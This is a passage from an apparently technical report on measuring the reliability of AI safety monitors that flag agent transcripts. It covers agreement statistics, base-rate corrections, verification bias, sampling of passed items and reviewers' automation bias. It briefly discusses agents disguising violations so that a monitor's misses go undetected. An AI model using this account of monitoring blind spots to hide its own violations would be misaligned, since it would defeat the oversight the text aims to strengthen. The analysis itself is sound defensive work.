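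Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π), AC1's term for chance agreement, is the chance that two unrelated judges with the same flag rate will disagree. So for a given agreement rate, AC1 rises as one verdict becomes more dominant, even though agreement is then easier to reach. In their example, two raters each say "positive" for 90% of items and agree as rarely as those rates allow, which is on 80% of items. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

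The objection is serious for monitors. In the running example, a monitor that flagged 1% of transcripts at random would agree with a faultless reviewer 98.02% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.980, slightly above the healthy monitor's 0.978. Its kappa and Youden's J would both be zero. Gwet's model also assumes that every verdict is either correct or a coin toss, but a monitor may miss a new kind of violation every time.

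Krippendorff's alpha can handle several judges and missing verdicts, but for one monitor and one reviewer with many items it nearly equals Scott's pi. Scott's pi treats both judges as sharing one flag rate, π, so its chance agreement is π² + (1 − π)². This differs little from Cohen's E unless the judges' actual flag rates are far apart.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the two judges' verdicts, with a flag written as 1 and a pass as 0. If the reviewer never errs, it is

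MCC = J × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

so it too combines the monitor's J with the base rate.

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, would drop the chance correction altogether. A doctor who sees worsening joint damage on an X-ray wants to know how likely a colleague is to see it too. Kappa does not answer this, because it depends on how varied the sample of patients is. They recommend calculating agreement on flags and agreement on passes separately:

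Positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Here a is the number of items both judges flag, d is the number both pass, and b and c are the numbers only one judge flags. In the running example, positive agreement is 46% and negative agreement is 99%. These two figures show that the judges agree mostly on harmless transcripts, which the overall agreement of 97.92% obscures. Positive agreement still changes with the base rate. De Vet and colleagues accept this because the chance that a second doctor confirms the first one's diagnosis does depend on how common the condition is.

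Applying all of these to the same four cases gives:

| | Healthy, 1% | Degraded, 1% | Healthy, 5% | Degraded, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Positive agreement | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

PABAK and AC1 stay above 0.9 throughout, even for a monitor that misses half of all violations. Alpha and positive agreement, like kappa, rise from the first column to the last. The Matthews correlation goes from 0.52 to 0.51, so an operator tracking it would see a steady value while the monitor's sensitivity nearly halved.

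### Is kappa's dependence on the base rate a fault?

Vach and Gerke think critics have exaggerated the problems of kappa, because any reasonable measure must depend on both the agreement rate and how common each verdict is. Two judges who both pass 99% of items will agree on nearly all of them regardless of skill, so their agreement is weak evidence of skill, and a good statistic should be lower in that case.

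For the *TRACE* dataset, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into records of simulated household tasks and asked three raters to check the resulting labels independently. The raters confirmed the label in 98.1% of 470 verdicts and were uncertain in the rest. On records that more than one rater reviewed, they agreed 90% to 100% of the time. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters, was as low as 0.45 in one session. Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to the first paradox, and they treat raw agreement as the main evidence that the labels are reliable and kappa as a conservative lower bound.

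They are right that the low kappa does not show careless rating. But their software inserted the faults and wrote the labels, so the raters probably saw few or no wrong labels. The raters' high agreement shows that they accept correct labels, but it is little evidence of whether they would have noticed an incorrect one. Kappa is low because the verdicts hardly varied, and that lack of variation limits what the check could establish. A batch of 300 transcripts with three violations has the same limit.

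This defence works for judging how much the agreement in a single study proves. But when someone tracks a monitor over time, kappa may change because the stream changed or because the monitor did, and they cannot tell which from kappa alone.

### Does Youden's J solve the problem?

In the four cases above, only Youden's J depends on the monitor alone. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing LLM judges and lists "net detection rate" among its other names. Collot and colleagues use judges to compare how often different AI models break a policy. The difference a judge measures between two models' violation rates is J times the true difference, so with a J of 0.88, a true difference of 4 points shows up as 3.52. They reject kappa for this purpose because it measures consistency between two judges, and they want accuracy against known labels.

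In one of their examples, two judges are tested on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations. The first catches 76% of violations and passes 85% of harmless responses, while the second catches 57% and passes 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has a higher J (0.61 to 0.49). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest J was the best at ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy.

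J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which may not suit an operator. If the monitor's specificity falls from 98% to 97%, J drops by only 0.01, but reviewers get 990 more false alarms a week. Collot and colleagues therefore advise also looking at both error rates.

A more basic difficulty is that J is independent of the base rate only if sensitivity and specificity stay constant. Both are averages over different kinds of items, so they can change when the mix changes. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of plain violations and 45% of disguised ones, and nine violations in ten are plain. Its sensitivity is then 90%, as in the running example. If agents learn to disguise their violations until only one in ten is plain, sensitivity falls to 50% and J to 0.48, even though the monitor still catches the same share of each kind.

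The operator needs to know about this fall because the monitor now misses half of the violations. The remedy is to train the monitor on disguised violations rather than look for a faulty software update. A steady J can also hide a fault. If disguised violations disappear for a month while the monitor's detection rate for plain ones drops from 95% to 90%, sensitivity stays at 90% and J does not change.

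A change in the base rate often comes with a change in the mix of violations. If violations become five times as common, the cause is probably something new, such as a trick that has spread among users, and the new violations may not resemble the old ones. An operator can guard against the effect of a changing mix by measuring sensitivity separately for each known kind of violation and averaging the results with fixed weights. This requires enough labelled cases of every kind, and it cannot cover kinds nobody has identified yet.

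Measured J values do vary this much. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark answers to biology questions as right or wrong. For the same judge, Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on answers by one language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.09 on answers by another, Gemma 3 12B. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 0.13 to 0.46, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes stable error rates across the models compared. They also acknowledge that judges may favour output from related models.

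J also depends on the base rate if the reference labels contain errors. Suppose an operator treats the fallible reviewer's verdicts as the truth. At a 1% base rate, the healthy monitor's measured J is only 0.18, because most of this reviewer's flags are false alarms that the monitor rightly passes. At 5%, it is 0.50. If the monitor degrades while the base rate rises from 1% to 5%, its measured J rises from 0.18 to 0.28 even though its true J falls from 0.88 to 0.48.

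### Estimating the base rate from the monitor's flags

If the base rate causes so much trouble, an operator might try to estimate it and allow for its changes. Rogan and Gladen published a method in 1978 that needs only the monitor's flag rate and its known error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. The flag rate q is made up of hits and false alarms:

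q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (s + c − 1)p + (1 − c), and solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. With the healthy monitor's flag rate of 2.88%, the estimate is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, which is 1%. If the flag rate rises to 6.40%, the estimate is 5%.

The method works well when only the base rate changes. In simulations for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the estimate stayed unbiased when the true share was 50% in the data under study and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the labelled data used to measure the judge's error rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in its tests, with an average bias below 0.007, but notes that the standard error grows in proportion to 1/J. By that rule, the standard error is nearly twice as large for a monitor with a J of 0.48 as for one with a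 J of 0.88.

The correction fails when the monitor has changed, because the operator is then putting outdated error rates into the formula. Here an operator continues to assume 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity:

| What changed | True base rate | Flag rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 2.88% | 1.0% |
| Base rate rises | 5% | 6.40% | 5.0% |
| Base rate rises, sensitivity falls to 50% | 5% | 4.40% | 2.7% |
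| Only sensitivity falls, to 50% | 1% | 2.48% | 0.5% |
| Only specificity falls, to 97% | 1% | 3.87% | 2.1% |

A large loss of sensitivity in the monitor makes violations seem rarer, which the operator may take as good news. A one-point loss of specificity makes them seem twice as common. Occasionally the estimated base rate is impossible, which reveals the fault. For example, the software update in the previous section, which cut sensitivity to 50% and raised specificity to 99%, would yield an estimate of −0.6%.

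Correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can mislead badly, as Fiedler's biology test shows. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points lower, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. An operator who measures a monitor's error rates in January and still uses them in June takes the same risk, because the rates may have changed.

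Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, but warns that passing this check is not enough. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet correcting both with the same error rates put Gemma 9 points behind the other model.

For a monitor, the equivalent check requires a fresh random sample with trustworthy labels in each period. Those labels alone give an estimate of the base rate, and the monitor's flags can make it more precise. Fiedler tested one such method, PPI++, with separate labels for each model. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, so even fresh labels did not fully make up for the judge's low J.

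## Theory: what is missed when only flagged or appealed cases are reviewed

A changing base rate does little harm if the operator has a fresh random sample with trustworthy labels. Most operators instead have reviewed flags and perhaps some appeals, and which cases these include depends on the monitor's own verdicts.

### What a review of flags can measure

Reviewing only flagged cases leaves the bottom row of the two-by-two table, which counts the unflagged cases, empty. After the software update in the running example, precision rose slightly even though sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%. Reviewers have about half as much to read, and they see none of the 500 violations that the monitor now misses each week.

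The number of confirmed violations does fall, from 900 to 500, but the reviewed flags cannot show whether the monitor missed more violations or agents committed fewer. If the monitor still caught 90% of violations, reviewers would also confirm 500 in a week when agents committed only 556. Without any assumption about the 98,510 transcripts that the monitor passed, anywhere from none to all of them could be violations, so the reviewed flags are compatible with any sensitivity from 0.5% to 100%.

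Specificity is easier to estimate. When violations are rare, almost every transcript is harmless, so the operator can approximate the false-alarm rate by dividing the number of false alarms by the week's total volume. For the updated monitor, that gives 990 in 100,000, or 0.99%, compared with a true rate of 1%. Flag review therefore measures precision directly and specificity approximately, but does not measure sensitivity.

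### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose screening test was normal. Accuracy figures based only on patients whose condition was checked suffer from "verification bias". *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from the late 1970s, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

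Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancer found | Projected cancers in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and correctly cleared 35 of the 60 healthy people, a specificity of 58%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones, so these figures leave out most of the cancers the scan missed. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, applies the cancer rate among biopsied people in each scan group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsied people with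 abnormal scans had cancer, which projects to 67 of 100, and one in eight of those with normal scans did, which projects to 50 of 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%.

For a monitor, let F be the number of flags and u the share of reviewed flags that are violations. Let P be the number of passes and v the share of sampled passes that turn out to be violations. Then

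Sensitivity = Fu / (Fu + Pv)

Suppose the operator reviews every flag and also draws 2,000 passed transcripts at random each week. With faultless reviewers and an average draw, the correction works like this:

| | Healthy monitor | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,880 | 1,490 |
| Violations among the flags | 900 | 500 |
| Passes | 97,120 | 98,510 |
| Violations in the sample of 2,000 passes | 2 | 10 |
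| Projected misses | 97 | 493 |
| Uncorrected sensitivity | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Corrected sensitivity | 90% | 50% |

The uncorrected figure hardly changes, while the corrected one shows the collapse. The corrected figure is imprecise, though, because each violation in the sample stands for about 49 in the stream. A sample with two violations is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 72% to 99%. In roughly one week in eight, the healthy monitor's sample would contain no violations, and the formula would give a sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the women checked after a negative result had the disease. If one of them had had it, the figure would have been 70%.

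Reviewer error distorts the results even more here. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who wrongly flags 3% of harmless transcripts, would report about 62 violations in the healthy monitor's sample, about 60 of them mistakenly. When the sample is scaled up, those mistakes add almost 3,000 false misses a week, and the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 21%. Rereading those 62 transcripts more carefully would take little work and remove most of the error.

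The correction also assumes that the choice of whom to check depended only on the test result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that precision is then unbiased even without a correction. If doctors also considered other facts about the patient, analysts can adjust for those facts if they were recorded, but they cannot tell from the data whether unrecorded facts played a part. Reviewers who pick passed transcripts because a colleague mentioned something odd, or who skip the long ones, break the assumption in ways the operator may never learn about. Drawing the sample at random ensures that the assumption holds.

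A related error arises when flagged and passed cases are checked in different ways. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of an elbow examination meant to rule out fractures. Patients who failed it had an X-ray, while most of those who passed got a telephone call a week or so later. The study treated the X-ray and the call as equally good evidence. Some patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, and a correction based on these 181 people put the reliability of a pass below the 97% the researchers wanted. An operator who reads flags closely but assumes a pass was right unless somebody complains makes the same error.

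### Selective labels

Machine learning researchers call this situation the "selective labels problem", after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. Their main example is bail. Researchers can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases the defendant, and the judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that no database contains.

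D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered this problem at a microlending company that wanted to test a model on its loan officers' past decisions. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right. There was no such record for loans the model would have approved but an officer had refused, because those loans were never made. The test could therefore reveal only one of the model's two kinds of error, just as reviewing only flagged cases reveals a monitor's false alarms but not its misses.

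Statistical weighting cannot fill this gap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections require every case to have had some chance of being labeled, which is rarely true under selective labels. If reviewers see only flagged transcripts, a transcript the monitor passed has no chance of being labeled. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming a similar condition and that recorded facts explain which cases were selected. When the people choosing the cases used unrecorded information, it can give only a range of estimates.

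Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* how misleading it can be to evaluate a model only on selected cases. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Within that group, the models ranked a patient who needed treatment for a blocked artery above one who did not 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked a patient who later had a serious cardiac event above one who did not 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

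Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with more disease, and a model trained on them learns to treat it as a sign of disease. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two groups were scored on different outcomes, since the untested patients had no artery examination. But models trained only on forms of the disease that an ECG does show still scored 68% to 71%, so the change of outcome probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A monitor could go wrong in the same way if its training labels came from transcripts that reviewers had opened after a tip-off.

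Some comparisons remain valid when only selected cases are labelled. D'Amour reports a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial can measure the difference in accuracy between decisions people make with and without AI help, even though outcomes are incomplete in both groups. An operator can use a simpler version of this idea after a software update by keeping the old monitor running in the background and reviewing everything that either version flags. If the old version catches 900 violations and the new one catches 500 in the same week's transcripts, the new version's sensitivity is 56% of the old one's, whatever the total number of violations. This would reveal a bad update, but not a new way of hiding violations that defeats both versions equally.

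### When the labels retrain the monitor

Selection does more harm when the reviewed flags also become training data. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe this process at a payment company. Every day a model scores the authorised transactions and sends the riskiest few to investigators, who call the cardholders and mark each transaction as genuine or fraudulent. The company uses these verdicts, its only recent labels, to update the model that will choose the next day's alerts.

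Suppose criminals find a new method of fraud that the model gives low scores. Investigators don't see these transactions, so the model gets no timely examples of the new fraud and keeps giving it low scores. The precision of the alerts, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend as the ongoing measure of performance, stays high as long as the model still detects the old methods.

Banks eventually learn about some of the fraud their investigators never reviewed, because cardholders dispute charges they did not make. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that some people check their statements much later than others and that disputes take time to process. After a set period, the system labels every undisputed transaction genuine, including any fraud that nobody noticed. They train one model on the investigators' recent verdicts and another on the older, nearly complete labels, then average the two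 models' outputs. They also tried the standard correction, which gives more weight to reviewed cases that resemble the whole stream of transactions, and found it ineffective. A company that monitors its own AI agents may have no equivalent of the cardholder, because a well-hidden violation can go unnoticed by everyone.

Whether misses or false alarms go unseen depends on what happens after a flag. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) considers fraud detectors that block the purchases they flag, so nobody ever finds out whether those purchases were honest. Missed frauds eventually come to light, but false alarms enter the training data as confirmed fraud.

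### Appeals

Appeals can reveal some of those false alarms, but users decide which removals to contest, so the cases are selected a second time. A trader who depends on an account for income has more reason to appeal than someone whose joke was removed, and some users do not know that they can appeal. People who broke the rules on purpose may accept the removal, or may appeal every removal because they lose nothing by doing so.

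Let the running example's monitor remove posts instead of flagging transcripts, and let faultless reviewers decide the appeals. The reversal rate, meaning the share of appealed removals that reviewers overturn, then depends heavily on who appeals:

| Monitor | Share of rightful removals appealed | Share of wrongful removals appealed | Appeals | Reversal rate | Removals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
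| Healthy | 10% | 30% | 684 | 87% | 69% |
| Healthy | 30% | 10% | 468 | 42% | 69% |
| After the update | 10% | 30% | 347 | 86% | 66% |

The first two rows describe the same monitor making the same mistakes. A clearer notice to users or a longer appeal form could change the reversal rate substantially without any change in the monitor. The reversal rate is also far from the share of harmless posts that the monitor wrongly removes, which is 2% in both rows. Readers of the reversal rates that platforms publish need to distinguish the two measures.

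In the last row, the monitor has lost nearly half its sensitivity, but the reversal rate barely changes and the number of appeals halves, which could be mistaken for an improvement. People can appeal a decision to leave a post up only if the platform allows it, and even then someone has to see the post and object to it.

### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers routinely check the documents that a filter discarded. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and with hundreds of thousands of emails to search, it uses keywords or a trained model to find them. The other side worries that the search missed some. In an "elusion test", reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents, known as the null set, and the elusion rate is the share that turns out to be relevant. EDRM's *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied* (2026) describes this test as standard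 practice.

A 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, available on FindLaw, shows how to read an elusion rate. Deal Genius had just produced 54 documents and had a null set of 590,706. It sampled 2,397 of these and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Even that low rate implies about 490 relevant documents in the whole null set, nine times as many as the company had just produced. Because the sample contained only two, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800. One further keyword search found 28 more relevant documents, and the special master ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search.

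The order gives 2% as an example of an elusion rate below which the parties might agree to stop searching, and warns that a low rate can mislead when the pile is large and relevant documents are rare. Such a benchmark would be useless for a monitor. In the running example, the elusion rate is 0.10% for the healthy monitor and 0.51% after the update, but a monitor that flagged nothing would also pass, with an elusion rate of 1%, the base rate. The operator has to convert the rate into a number of misses and compare that with the number of hits, as the Begg and Greenes formula does.

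The size of Deal Genius's sample was deliberate. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough to estimate an elusion rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and the field became somewhat fixated on that number. Two percentage points of the healthy monitor's passes is 1,942 transcripts, nearly twice the number of violations in the entire stream. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that lawyers mistake this margin for the margin on recall, which is several times wider. In their view, a sample of 2,400 may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success. That fits the worked correction above, where 2,000 passes were barely enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 50%.

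Grossman and Cormack make two further criticisms that apply to monitors. First, reviewers often know, or can guess, that a document comes from the discarded pile, and then tend to find what they expect. An operator can prevent this by mixing flagged transcripts into the sample without marking them. Second, lawyers test only one of several stages. If keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human readers recognise 75% of what the software finds, the whole process finds 42%. Many monitors also sit behind a cheaper filter, so a sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag will contain nothing that the filter dropped. In the dispute EDRM describes, the plaintiffs asked for a sample of the documents excluded before review began, and the court refused.

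The main drawback of sampling passed transcripts is the reading time. Reviewers would have to read about 970 of the healthy monitor's passes, on average, to find one violation, compared with about three of its flagged transcripts. If the monitor scores each transcript, the operator can sample more heavily from passes that scored just below the threshold for a flag, then reweight the results to match the true proportions. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring passes contain 80 of the 100 misses. A random sample of 1,000 of them would contain 16 misses on average, while 2,000 drawn from all passes would contain about two. But the monitor gives a low score to any violation it completely fails to recognize, so the operator still needs to sample some low-scoring passes.

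Hospitals may soon need something similar. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) discuss systems that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, which British law does not yet allow. The usual audits compare the AI's report with a radiologist's, but these X-rays would have no radiologist's report. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI calls normal, because they expect reports of harm to be too rare to rely on.

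### The case for reviewing flags

Operators have a good reason to spend their reviewers' time on flags. In the running example, 2,000 flags contain 625 violations that someone can stop, while 2,000 passes contain two. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that fraud investigators must focus on the most suspicious transactions and would ignore requests to check ordinary ones just to gather information. Each of these checks would leave a risky transaction unexamined.

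Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies this trade-off with simulated audits on fraud datasets. Random checks of automated decisions provide the evidence needed to trust the automation, but they take up analyst time that the automation was meant to save. In the simulations, too few checks produced evidence too slowly to justify automating much, while too many increased the total workload. Deng also proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast conditions change, so an operator still needs to repeat an elusion test after a clean result.

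Flag review also detects a surge of false alarms well. If the healthy monitor's specificity fell from 98% to 95%, false alarms would rise from 1,980 to 4,950 a week and precision would drop from 31% to 15%. Reviewers would notice within days. Such a surge affects safety as well as cost, since Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may start to ignore alerts when too many are false. Precision alone can't identify the cause, because it would also fall, to 18%, if the monitor stayed the same and violations became half as common. In that case false alarms would stay near 2,000 a week, so counting them distinguishes the two cases.

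These arguments justify spending most of the reviewers' time on flags, but not all of it. After the software update, reviewers have 1,390 fewer flags to read each week. If they used that time to read randomly chosen passes, they would find about seven violations a week, compared with one or two if the monitor were still healthy.

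## Experiments on reviewers who see the AI's verdict

A well-drawn sample helps only if reviewers judge it independently, and they may not if they know the monitor's verdict. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict instead of using one's own judgment. Researchers first described it in aviation, and in 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed the bias to limited attention. People most often skip checking the machine's verdict when their minds are already busy.

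*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw a suggested rating beside each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

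### A model of deference

Suppose that reviewers copy the monitor's verdict with probability q and otherwise judge as they would in a blind review, where they would agree with it at rate A. The agreement rate that the operator observes, S, is then

S = q + (1 − q)A

and the disagreement rate is

1 − S = (1 − q)(1 − A)

If reviewers copy 30% of the monitor's verdicts and agree with it 90% of the time when they judge independently, the operator sees 93% agreement. If the monitor degrades until independent agreement is only 80%, observed agreement falls to 86% if copying remains at 30%. But if copying rises to 65%, observed agreement stays at 93%, because reviewers disagree twice as often when they judge independently but do so in half as many cases.

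The operator cannot work out A from S without knowing q. Cohen's kappa does not help either, since copied verdicts count as agreement beyond chance. A worsening monitor may even increase copying, if its extra false alarms leave reviewers less time for each item.

Copying at a constant rate also weakens the signal. In the running example, when sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, the fallible reviewer's agreement drops by 0.24 percentage points in a blind review. If that reviewer copies 65% of verdicts, agreement drops by 0.08 points.

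Experiments with deliberately wrong advice give an estimate of q. People given correct advice are right if they copy it or judge correctly themselves, while people given wrong advice are right only if they don't copy it and judge correctly themselves. If the two sets of cases are equally hard, q is the difference between the two accuracy rates. For the radiologists, this is 60% for the inexperienced and 37% for the very experienced.

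### Clinicians advised by language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether training protects people from automation bias. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

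Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top-choice diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. If that whole gap arose in the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about 37 points, which gives a q of 37%. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, so the copying rate among those who did was probably higher.

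*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and citations of CORA, a language model that searches medical texts, and could change their answers. The trial had no group without AI advice, so the comparison is with each physician's own first answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

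According to the published counts, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong in 48 of the 736 decisions. Comparing CORA with the physicians' first answers would have revealed all 48 errors. Seeing CORA's answer improved the physicians' decisions overall, but in 17 of these 48 cases they abandoned their own correct answer, so a comparison with their final answers would have revealed only 31 of the errors.

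The physicians switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, compared with 35% when they were right and CORA was wrong, so they were not copying it blindly. The single q in the model is therefore a simplification. Deference hides more of the monitor's new mistakes when they are convincing. Reviewers will probably object if an update makes the monitor flag obviously harmless transcripts, but they are less likely to object if it starts to give plausible reasons for passing harmful ones.

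### The same items with and without the verdict

The most direct way to measure how much seeing the AI's verdict inflates agreement is to have people judge the same items with and without it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers labelled quotations from community conversations, for example by marking that a speaker mistrusts vaccines. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations without help, and other groups of five saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

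Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.47 against the labels made without suggestions to 0.79 against those made with them. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The number of quotations labeled as giving "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination rose from four without suggestions to 19 with them.

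These annotators were not professional moderators. Many quotations had more than one reasonable label, so accepting a suggestion was not necessarily a mistake, but the resulting agreement is still useless as a check on the suggestions.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on a task with clearer right answers. They built an AI rater that searches the web and decides whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer is accurate. Separate groups, each of about 72 people, checked sentences either unaided or with one of nine displays of the AI's work. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was right 60.5% of the time.

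| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% | 58% |
| Its search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% | 62% |
| The same plus its reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% | about 74% |

The last column follows from the others, because a person who misjudges a sentence that the AI also misjudged has agreed with the AI. Showing the reasoning and verdicts raised agreement by about 16 points but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People became more accurate on the sentences the AI got right and less accurate on those it got wrong. An operator who watched only agreement would have preferred this display to the one with quotations alone, even though the quotations made people more accurate.

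*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) found an increase of the same size. Human assessors judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence written by an AI. They agreed with GPT-4o's verdict 56% of the time when they couldn't see it and 72% when they could. The first figure comes from 22 topics and the second from 14 different ones, so easier topics could explain part of the gap.

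Some of the additional agreement may also have been justified. Thakur and colleagues had an independent person reassess 537 sampled pairs, and this person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors (kappa of 0.27 versus 0.07). Seeing a second opinion can help assessors correct some careless errors. The agreement rate among reviewers who see the AI's verdict includes both such corrections and copying, and doesn't show how much of each there is.

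*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found little inflation in a small test. Two annotators checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and agreement was between 70% and 80%. It fell only slightly when the researchers hid the labels. With so few annotators and texts, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

People who build AI benchmarks often rely on checks in which the reviewer sees the AI's label. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments about proposed US regulations, one of the researchers checked a sample of 102 labels from a language model and disagreed with five, or 4.9%. *DOCKET* describes this as a verification check, not blind re-annotation. If the researcher had copied half of the labels, a blind review would have found about twice as many disagreements.

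In *RITE* (2026), an AI judge decides whether a shopping agent has completed a task despite faulty tools. Three people assessed each of 100 runs, and the software locked their answers before showing them the judge's verdict. The majority disagreed with the judge on 24 runs, 22 of which the majority rated a success and the judge a failure. From such a lopsided pattern, an operator can tell that the judge is too strict.

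### What makes reviewers defer more

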